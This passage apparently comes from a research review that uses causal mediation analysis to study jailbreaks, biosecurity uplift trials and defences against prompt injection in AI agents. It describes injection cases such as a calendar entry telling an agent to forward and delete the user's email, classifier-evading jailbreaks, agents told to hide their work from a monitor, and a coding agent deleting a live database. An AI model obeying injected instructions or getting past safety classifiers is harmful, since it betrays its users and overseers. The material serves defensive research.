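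In an invented example, a model answers 10% of plain harmful requests and 90% of jailbroken ones. The jailbreak also lowers the accuracy of its answers from 80% to 40%. The share of requests that get a correct answer is then as follows:

| | Accuracy with plain wording (80%) | Accuracy with jailbreak wording (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 10% of requests | 8% | 4% |
| Model answers 90% of requests | 72% | 36% |

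The jailbreak raises the share of correct answers from 8% to 36%, a total effect of 28 points. If we add the jailbreak's wording first and then let compliance change, the direct effect of the wording is −4 points and the indirect effect through compliance is 32. If we change compliance first, the indirect effect is 64 points, which brings the share to 72%, and the direct effect is −36. An attacker would get 72% from a jailbreak that worked just as often but didn't make the answers worse, so the tax protects people only as long as attackers cannot find such a jailbreak.

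### Do more capable models lose less?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five science benchmarks, most of them about biology, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). The questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them even without a jailbreak, and the comparison mainly measures answer quality. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

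The table gives accuracy on two of the benchmarks, and the average relative loss over all five.

| Model | Biosecurity, plain | Biosecurity, jailbroken | Graduate science, plain | Graduate science, jailbroken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
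| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort comes from a DNA cloning benchmark, which has only 33 questions, judging by the scores. Its accuracy there fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, while the loss on the other four benchmarks was between 0% and 6.3%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort was more accurate on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore get more accurate answers by jailbreaking Opus 4.6 than by using Sonnet 4.5, even if Sonnet 4.5 never refused.

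Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried, 19 encode the question, so the model has to decode it before answering. Opus 4.5 could decode four of these codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.79). So the tax fell partly because the models got better at decoding. In Nikolić and colleagues' attacks with the highest tax, another language model rewrites the prompt. They told it not to change the question, but if the rewriting still made the question confusing or incomplete, a more capable target model could not necessarily recover the original.

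The two studies also cover different ranges of ability. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B scored 82.8% on the biosecurity questions, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The jailbreak tax may stay roughly constant up to about this level of ability and then fall in more capable models.

The difference in scoring cannot explain the low accuracy losses for Opus 4.6. Nikolić and colleagues exclude refusals when calculating accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues count them as wrong answers, which can only make the loss look larger. The study by Zhu and colleagues is the better guide for recent models, although it covers only one developer's models.

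Some attacks barely affect the model's answer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking targets a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content. It places a machine-generated string before the question, and the answering model can ignore this string. In tests with 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Under the attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy on the benchmarks. Strings that worked better against the classifier did not reduce accuracy more. Most of the other jailbreaks no longer get past the classifier, so their effect on accuracy matters less in practice.

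Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology research tasks to an agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, with losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers suggest that a complicated prompt takes up capacity needed for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over many steps, but they did not test this explanation. The result is preliminary because the agents were supposed to work in code throughout, to hide from a monitor, but did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns. Despite the drop in scores, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

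### Which requests does the model answer?

An earlier benchmark for agents, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), separated refusal from competence. A user asks an agent to carry out one of 110 malicious tasks, or a variant of one, using simulated tools. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent emailed the right address, and a partly completed task gets partial credit. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, such as finding a consulate and reporting a lost passport.

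| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, plain request | 48.9% | 85.2% |
| Harm score, plain request | 48.4% | 13.5% |
| Refusals, jailbroken | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| Harm score, jailbroken | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Harm score, jailbroken, refused tasks left out | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| Score on harmless counterparts, refused tasks left out | 89.9% | 82.0% |

The last two rows are close together, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak did little damage to the agents' abilities.

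Claude and GPT-4o seem to have scored higher for harm on the plain requests they did not refuse than under the jailbreak. Claude refused all but 14.8% of the plain requests and averaged a harm score of 13.5% across all of them. If refused tasks scored zero, it averaged about 91% on the rest, compared with 82% under the jailbreak. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 95%, compared with 84%. The true figures for plain requests are probably somewhat lower, because an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses.

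This gap could be a jailbreak tax, but it could also arise because the two averages cover different tasks. Claude carried out about a seventh of the tasks without a jailbreak and about five sixths with one. The tasks it accepted without a jailbreak were probably the mildest, and they may also have been the easiest. Comparing the jailbroken runs with the harmless counterparts avoids this problem, but the paired tasks may still differ in difficulty, as with reporting a lost passport to a consulate and ordering a forged one.

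Leaving out refusals can create a tax where none exists, or hide a real one. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which the original model always answers correctly, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 60% right. Its accuracy is 80%. Now suppose that a jailbreak does nothing to the quality of the answers but gets the model to answer only half of the questions:

| Questions the jailbroken model answers | Accuracy on those questions | Apparent tax |
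|---|---|---|
| 40 easy, 10 hard | 92% | −15% |
| 25 easy, 25 hard | 80% | 0% |
| 10 easy, 40 hard | 68% | 15% |

The true tax is zero in every row. We can correct the comparison by calculating the original model's accuracy only on the questions that the jailbroken model answered. In principal stratification, these are the questions that both versions answer. We cannot fully observe that group with ordinary refusals, but we can in this design because the original model answers everything.

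Selection cannot explain the largest taxes that Nikolić and colleagues report. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 6.1% of the school maths problems wrong. If a jailbreak drew answers to half of the problems, including all the ones the model originally got wrong, the apparent tax would still be only 6.5%. Selection is harder to rule out for the biosecurity results. The original model got 20.8% of those questions wrong, and one attack drew answers to fewer than 20%, so in principle the attack could have drawn answers only to questions that the original model got wrong.

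The lack of a refusal is also weak evidence that the model did what the user wanted. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o accept a request to encourage self-harm and then write a post discouraging self-harm. Such a run counts as a non-refusal and gets a low score, so the model's resistance looks like incompetence.

### What novices can do with a model

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

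*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 of them could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

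The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The models' effect on the completion rate could have been anywhere from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6.

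Other results favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

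The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions from six benchmarks, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks from two more benchmarks under one condition or the other. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

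The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. If we take the 5% as exact, the interval for the ratio of accuracies is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The studies' results are consistent with this, but the studies also differ in other ways. Answering one question correctly is much easier than completing weeks of laboratory work, and ten people supplied all the data for six of the eight benchmarks.

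### Access is not the same as text

Both studies compare people with and without access to models. In the laboratory trial, the researchers assigned access at random, so the difference between the groups measures the total effect of access.

The group with only the internet is the baseline for harm, because it shows what similar people could have achieved without a model. The measured harm therefore depends on what resources this group has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the scientific paper that described the key method. People with models scored 53.4%, and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the advantage of having a model, since nobody had to search for the paper.

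The total effect includes everything that access to the models changes. People with access may follow the output, but they may also search the web less, feel more confident, waste time on bad advice, or hardly use the models. In the laboratory trial, people exchanged between almost no text and 1.4 million tokens with the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

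Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this doesn't show that the output was useless. The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used the model, and people who are struggling may ask for more help. Comparisons among the people who received good advice have the same problem.

People using models can also do worse than a model working alone. In the computer study, the best model alone scored 49.2% on a test of molecular biology, while novices with models scored 25.3%. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A benchmark score for a model's output can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person will achieve with it.

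Refusals had little to do with these results. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and 89.6% of the people with models in the computer study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The studies therefore come close to measuring the effect of access to a model that always complies. We can't halve the measured effect to estimate that of a model that refuses half of all requests, because people can rephrase a refused request and try again. People in the laboratory trial had many chances to do so, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, more than 800 over the eight weeks.

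### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The laboratory trial alone does not show whether the models gave poor advice or the novices could not carry out good advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. They studied a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, then join them by hand.

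Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, including some wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people followed a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. So of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out in the lab.

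Part of the disappointing result therefore seems to come from the quality of the output. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that they handle poorly written prompts better. Repeating the trial with those models could show a larger effect.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task. If everyone who requested materials had received a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed it. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Similarly, the requests that a jailbroken model answers may differ from the ones it refuses.

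### How to isolate the effect of the text

To measure what the output itself contributes, a trial would have to assign texts to people at random, instead of access. The researchers would collect the texts beforehand and give each person one of the following, with no other access to a model:

| Text | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| The best published source on the task | Baseline |
| An answer to the plain request, from a model that does not refuse | What the model's text adds to the baseline |
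| An answer to the jailbroken request | How much the jailbreak tax matters to a person |
| A refusal | Whether a refusal itself gives anything away |

Each group would need many different texts, because a single text might be unusually good or bad. The texts should also be similar in length and layout, so that participants don't do better because one kind is easier to read. A short comprehension test would show whether participants had read the text. As in the laboratory trial, the tasks would have to be safe substitutes for dangerous ones, and graders should not know what each participant received.

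Such a trial would miss the help that comes from asking follow-up questions. But when people can ask questions, they partly determine the text they receive. Someone who describes a failed experiment clearly gets better advice than someone who only says that it didn't work, and may also be better at laboratory work. Fresh and Shin's hypothetical experiment with polite and rude chatbots has the same problem, since the participants influence each conversation.

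A compromise is to let people talk to the model freely and intervene at a single point. In the DNA task, for example, the researchers could wait until everyone had written down a plan and then give a correct plan to a randomly chosen half. The difference in success rate between the halves would measure how much errors in the plans had lowered it. The success rate in the half with the correct plan would show how far lack of practical skill limits novices, without the selection that affects the 41%.

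These trials would have to be large if success is as rare as it was in the laboratory. If the comparison group's completion rate were 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. For cell culture, where more than half of the comparison group succeeded, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one Hong and colleagues observed.

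## Which defences does the split help to choose?

A defence against malicious instructions can make the model comply less often, or it can reduce the harm when the model does comply. Developers lower compliance by training a model to ignore commands in emails, filtering out suspicious messages, or hiding untrusted text from the model. They limit harm with restricted permissions, spending caps, human approval, and sandboxes, which confine an agent to a set of permitted actions. Information-flow rules, which track where data came from and restrict what an agent may do with it, can do both.

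### How much each defence saves

In the invented inbox example, the assistant complies in 40% of attacked runs. Harm follows in 60% of those runs and in 5% of the others, so the harm rate under attack is

$$0.05 + 0.40 \times (0.60 - 0.05) = 0.27$$

| Defence | Compliance | Harm rate when the assistant complies | Harm rate under attack | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 27% | |
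| Halves compliance | 20% | 60% | 16% | 11 |
| Halves harm among complying runs | 40% | 30% | 15% | 12 |
| Both | 20% | 30% | 10% | 17 |

Alone, the two defences reduce harm by 11 and 12 points. Together they reduce it by 17 points rather than 23, because 6 points are harm that either defence would prevent alone. So a sandbox that halves the harm among complying runs reduces total harm by 12 points for a company with no other defence, but by 6 points for one that has already halved compliance.

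Neither defence removes the direct effect of 3 points, which includes harm from refusals that quote the account number. A filter that removed account numbers from summaries might remove this effect. Testers who counted only attempted transfers could easily overlook such a filter.

### When a defence stops the least harmful attacks

The 16% in the table is based on the assumption that the defence stops complying runs regardless of how harmful they would have been. Suppose half of the 40 complying runs have a 30% chance of ending in harm and the other half have a 90% chance. The average is still 60%, but the result now depends on which 20 runs the defence stops.

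| Complying runs that the defence stops | Harm rate under attack | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 with a 30% chance of harm | 22% | 5 |
| A random 20 | 16% | 11 |
| The 20 with a 90% chance of harm | 10% | 17 |

Compliance falls from 40% to 20% in every row, so a benchmark that counts attempts would give all three defences the same score. In the top row, the harm rate among complying runs rises from 60% to 90% because the defence removed milder cases, not because it made compliance more dangerous.

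Defences stop some attacks more than others. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, tested a classifier called PI Detector with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It cut the success rate of attacks that posed as an important message from the user from 33.0% to 4.3%, but only from 32.9% to 10.2% when the attacks also told the agent which tools to use. These figures don't show how much harm each attack would have done. But an attacker who knows the right tool may be better both at getting past a classifier and at getting the stolen data out. If so, the defence would be closer to the top row. Safety training could have the opposite bias if it made a model more reluctant to demand a ransom than to send an innocuous email.

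To find out, testers need to record how harmful each attack would be. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, includes a judge that compares the attacker's goal with the response the user should have received. The judge labels the goal harmful only if the difference would have a concrete and non-trivial consequence, such as a financial loss or the exposure of private data. Because the judge rates the goal, its label doesn't show whether a particular run caused harm. Testers could check this more directly by replaying each run that the defence stopped, with the defence switched off, and counting how many end in harm.

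### AgentSentry's four replays

Some recent defences make causal comparisons while the agent is working, to determine whether a planned action comes from the user's request or from text that an attacker may have written. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this each time a tool returns a result, before the agent acts on it. It restores the agent's state at that moment and compares what the agent would do under four conditions, without carrying out the replayed actions.

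| Replay | User's request | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | as written | as received |
| Probe | replaced by a probe | as received |
| Probe, cleaned | replaced by a probe | suspicious passages removed |
| Original, cleaned | as written | suspicious passages removed |

The probe is a fixed prompt that tells the model to quote any passage in the tool result meant to control it, and to state the action the passage would lead to. Cleaning removes the quoted passages and keeps the rest.

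Let a be the action the agent was about to take, b the action that the probe revealed, and p the share of replays in which an action appears. The four scores are

$$S_L = p_{\text{original}}(a) - p_{\text{original, cleaned}}(a)$$

$$S_M = p_{\text{probe}}(b) - p_{\text{probe, cleaned}}(b)$$

$$S_U = p_{\text{original}}(a) - p_{\text{probe}}(a)$$

$$S_R = p_{\text{original, cleaned}}(a) - p_{\text{probe, cleaned}}(a)$$

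The main tests used one replay per condition, without random sampling, so every p was 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if S_L and S_M are both positive, meaning cleaning the tool result removes both the planned action and the action the probe revealed. It also raises an alarm if the scores shift towards the attacker's text over three successive tool results, or if the agent plans a consequential action that an earlier probe revealed. After an alarm, the agent continues the user's task with the cleaned text.

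In one test, a user asked for help scheduling a lunch. A calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The probe found these instructions at once, so S_M was 1 from the start, indicating an attack. S_L stayed at 0 while the agent looked up a contact and created the lunch event, because the agent would have done both without the instructions. When the agent then planned to read the unread email, S_L rose to 1, indicating that the agent had started to comply, and AgentSentry intervened.

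Zhang and colleagues ran 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, the average success rate was 26% to 39%, depending on the model. With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate was 0.39% for each model. The agents completed the user's task and avoided the attacker's in 76.10% of attacked runs on average. AgentSentry intervened needlessly in 2.06% to 5.15% of 97 harmless tasks. In a test with Qwen3-Max, it more than doubled the running time.

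Removing the attacker's text worked much better than stopping the agent. Of 560 attacks on office tasks, none succeeded against either the full AgentSentry system, which removes the text, or a version that ended the run at every alarm. But the agent completed 92.3% of the users' tasks with the full system and only 55.4% with the version that ended the run.

AgentSentry did less well on harder attacks. Eleven of 96 attacks succeeded in workflows where the malicious text took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or was spread over several documents. Two of 19 attacks designed to defeat its mechanism also succeeded. Both presented a false recipient as fact, so the probe had no command to quote. Seip and colleagues' lookalike address worked the same way.

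### Why the scores are not natural effects

Zhang and colleagues call the tool result the mediator. In the causal diagram for the inbox, however, the tool result contains the malicious instruction, so changing it changes the treatment, X. S_L therefore shows whether the instruction changed what the agent was about to do, which is the effect of X on compliance in a single run. Estimating a natural indirect effect would require changing compliance while keeping the malicious email in place, and then measuring the harm. None of the four replays changes compliance in this way or measures harm.

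S_L and S_R do add up, much as natural effects do, because the term for the original request with a cleaned tool result cancels:

$$S_L + S_R = p_{\text{original}}(a) - p_{\text{probe, cleaned}}(a)$$

But this total is the effect of replacing both the user's request and the attacker's text, and the scores divide it between those two inputs. Mediation analysis instead divides the effect of one input between two paths.

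S_L is arguably more useful than a natural effect for a guard that only decides whether to allow an action, since it requires no assumptions about harm. It doesn't help decide which alarms matter most, because S_L is 1 whether the agent was about to leak a bank statement or recommend the wrong hotel.

### Other defences that compare replays

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, check only consequential actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. Before the agent takes one, they remove each part of its input in turn and measure how much less likely the action becomes:

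$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Here Y is the planned action, although elsewhere it is harm. C is the whole input, and X is the part they remove. Suppose the assistant has a 40% chance of forwarding the statement. Without the user's request for a summary the chance is 35%, and without the malicious email it is 0.1%. The request has an influence of 0.13 and the email 5.99. Because the untrusted email has more influence than the user's request, another model cleans the email, and the assistant plans again without the reasoning it wrote after reading the original email. A small model calculates the influences, since many commercial models do not provide the necessary probabilities.

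In Kim and colleagues' own tests, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average. In a shopping benchmark called DoomArena, where another language model adapts the injection to the conversation, CausalArmor cut the success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%.

Removing one part at a time can miss an attack that appears in several places. If two emails contain the same command, removing only one may change nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread their influence over several texts, and they advise using CausalArmor alongside restricted permissions and user confirmation.

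AttriGuard, a system from He and colleagues, rewrites untrusted text instead of removing it. A language model turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text asks for the file to be sent. The agent then repeats its latest step with the rewritten text and the same history of actions. If it no longer makes an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original call. This should block calls that depend on an attacker's commands in the text and keep those that the user's request supports.

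No attack with fixed wording succeeded against AttriGuard in He and colleagues' tests on four models. They also let an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence try up to 200 times on each of 61 tasks. The attacker succeeded on 6.56% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% with Llama 3.3 70B.

Both systems did worse when Zhang and colleagues compared them with AgentSentry:

| Defence | Attack success, developers' own tests | Attack success, AgentSentry's comparison | Needless interventions, AgentSentry's comparison |
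|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 0.29% on average, 3.65% on DoomArena | 12.0% to 13.0% | 45.4% to 66.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% with fixed attacks, 6.56% and 9.84% with adaptive ones | 1.5% to 7.3% | 20.6% to 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% on AgentDojo, 11.5% in long workflows | 0% | 2.1% to 5.2% |

The developers of one system ran this comparison, so an independent test could give a different ranking. The tests also covered different attacks. He et al. had left out 62 of 944 attacks, either because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something or because the user had told the agent to follow the untrusted text. AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop attacks that only change what the agent writes. AgentSentry's tests included such attacks, for example an injection that made the agent praise a particular hotel. The change of models may also have weakened CausalArmor. Kim et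 al. found that the small model worked best when it resembled the agent's own model, and they mostly paired Google's Gemma and Gemini, while the comparison used GPT and Qwen models.

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* introduces CausalTrace, which tests whether an attacker's text caused the harm, whereas all three systems above test whether it caused an action. CausalTrace builds a causal graph of the agent's run, with links that show where one step supplied data to another, passed trust to it or made it possible. It then uses the graph to calculate whether the harmful outcome would have occurred if something had blocked the injection. This is close to the total effect of X on Y in one run, and the graph also shows the steps in between. But CausalTrace doesn't rerun the agent, so its answer can be wrong if the graph is missing a link. For example, the graph may not show another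 way the agent would have reached the same outcome.

### Limiting the damage

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser. Rules about clicks are hard to write because a click at the same position can open an email or delete it. The sandbox instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website, because their meaning is clearer. For example, a rule could let the agent check out one Amazon cart worth up to $50. Without the limit of one cart, an attacker could have the agent buy two carts for $49 each.

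The sandbox test replaced the agent with 12 scripts that carry out attackers' goals on the code-sharing site GitLab, such as stealing access tokens. In mediation terms, this holds compliance at 1 and also makes the attempt fully competent. The sandbox's policies blocked the attacks and added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken. More persuasive injections would not help an attacker against such a policy, since the test already assumes that the agent obeys.

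The policy has to be right, however. A language model chooses it from a list that the website's developers have written, and the user confirms it. The models tested chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks, but some of their mistakes let the agent do more than it needed to. The sandbox also cannot stop an attack that uses a permitted action. If the user asks the agent to comment on a post, an injection might change the comment's content.

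Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared several kinds of defence. They rebuilt publicly reported incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models in them. They also wrote variants of some incidents to get around the defence. Adding up their results for the five models gives the following:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, variant written to get around the defence |
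|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as permissions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so they are only a rough guide to which defence is best. Many checks on tool calls failed because they matched the form of an action, and the variant achieved the same result in a different form.

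The perfect score for confirmation depends on a simulated user who approved only what the task required. Real users may approve a transfer because the malicious email includes a convincing pretext, or because they have stopped reading the requests. In the inbox example, a user who stopped 90% of the harmful transfers would cut the harm rate under attack from 27% to 5.4%, and one who stopped half would cut it to 15%. Even with an ideal user, GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234).

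*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an agent designed to need fewer approvals. It keeps untrusted text hidden until it needs to read it. After reading the text, it must get approval for consequential actions, unless the user has vouched for the text. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. A user can vouch once for an email containing a ten-item to-do list instead of approving ten actions. But if that email contains an injection, the agent can then obey it without asking again.

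On WASP, the web benchmark, attacks diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. The WASP tasks did not require reading the untrusted text, so this result comes mainly from preventing compliance. The rules on consequential actions would matter more in tasks that require the agent to read untrusted text.

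*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also describes a defence that hides untrusted text from the agent. A separate model reads the text and can return only restricted answers, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. None of the paper's strengthened WASP attacks succeeded, and the median cost of a task rose by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84. The restricted answers leave no way to pass a command to the agent, but a fake review could still lead the separate model to return a misleading number. The user might then buy a bad product even though the agent never complied with an injected command.

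### Harm without an attacker

Some defences that limit damage also help when nobody is attacking. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In one of those 62, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Filtering out malicious instructions would not have helped, because there were none. Separate credentials for the live database could have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it.

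Mediation analysis can undervalue such defences because the total effect leaves out harm that would have happened without an attack. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 runs of the inbox assistant include an attack. Then 27 of the attacked runs and 198 of the other 9,900 would end in harm. Eliminating compliance would prevent 22 of these 225 cases, while a safeguard that prevented a quarter of the harm in unattacked runs would prevent about 50. A theft may do far more harm than a bad summary, so a company should weight each case by how much harm it does.

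### Is the total effect enough?

A company could choose between defences without the split by running the same attacks with each defence in place and picking the one with the lowest rate of harm. This method is sound as long as the model, the tools and the attacks stay the same, and it needs none of the assumptions of mediation analysis.

But these things change often, and a change may affect only one step. Suppose the company has a sandbox that halves the harm among complying runs, and that the other harm rates in the inbox example stay as they were:

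| Compliance under attack | Harm without the sandbox | Harm with the sandbox | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as before | 27% | 15% | 12 |
| 10%, after a switch to a more resistant model | 10.5% | 7.5% | 3 |
| 80%, after attackers find a better wording | 49% | 25% | 24 |

Knowing that the sandbox saved 12 points is not enough to predict the 3 or the 24. Someone who has measured the two steps separately can predict each from the new compliance rate. The company might decide that a slow or expensive sandbox is not worth keeping to save 3 points, or keep it in case it would save 24. If the company gives the assistant a payment tool that the sandbox does not cover, the sandbox may save nothing in runs that use this tool, while a defence that lowers compliance could work as well as before.

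In tests of the CELLMATE sandbox, for example, Meng and colleagues ran the WASP attacks on real agents. Fewer than 17% of the attacks succeeded with OpenAI's o1, and fewer than 7% with the other models. Even a perfect sandbox could therefore have reduced the harm by only a few percentage points on most models. The tests showed the sandbox's value against stronger attacks only when the researchers assumed that the agent would comply.

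Changing the model also affects some defences more than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests with instructions and labels, harm still occurred in 4% of sessions for three of the models, but in 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow untrusted text more readily. With checks on tool calls, the rate was between 2% and 5% for all five. A company that tested labels on one of the three more resistant models and then switched to a cheaper one could see much more harm than it had measured.

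Stronger attacks can reveal differences between defences that had looked equally good. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues found that AttriGuard, PromptArmor and MELON let through none of the fixed attacks in a sample of 61 tasks. Against the automated attacker, the attack success rates were 6.56% for AttriGuard, 29.51% for PromptArmor and 81.97% for MELON. The split could not have predicted these numbers, since they depend on how well each defence withstands an attacker who studies it. The split could help a company estimate how much harm would follow if the defence against compliance failed.

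Such an estimate assumes that 60% of complying runs will still cause harm when the compliance rate changes. This may be wrong if the new model is also more competent, or if it resists all but the most dangerous attacks. The company can check by running recorded attacks in the new system, as Meng and colleagues did with their scripts, and by counting how many of the new model's own attempts succeed.

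## What does the split change in training?

Training can also target either step. A trainer can penalise a model for trying to follow a malicious instruction, or for the damage its output does. The table applies both penalties to the four outcomes of the inbox attack, using invented values: 3 for any attempt, 10 for a theft, and 4 for a refusal that leaks account details.

| What happens | Reward on compliance alone | Reward on harm alone | Both |
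|---|---|---|---|
| The statement reaches the thief | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| The assistant tries, nothing arrives | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| The assistant ignores the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant refuses, and the refusal leaks the details | 0 | −4 | −4 |

If the reward depends only on harm, a failed attempt to cause harm gets the same reward as no attempt. Suppose an assistant complies in 40% of attacked runs but is so unskilled that only 5% of its complying runs end in harm, the same rate as when it resists. If all losses are equal, complying scores no worse on average than resisting, so training doesn't discourage it. If a more capable version complies just as often but 60% of its complying runs end in harm, the harm rate under attack rises from 5% to 27%. Stronger Claude models show a similar trend, losing less of their accuracy when jailbroken.

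A reward based only on compliance gives a perfect score to a refusal that still leaks information. It deducts the same 3 points whether the attacker wanted an innocuous email or a ransom demand, so a model can improve its score as much by avoiding harmless slips as by avoiding thefts.

### Penalising compliance

Chen and colleagues penalise compliance in Meta-SecAlign, a method that trains models to treat instructions in untrusted data as data. Software marks which part of the input is the user's request and which is untrusted, and the model learns to act only on the request.

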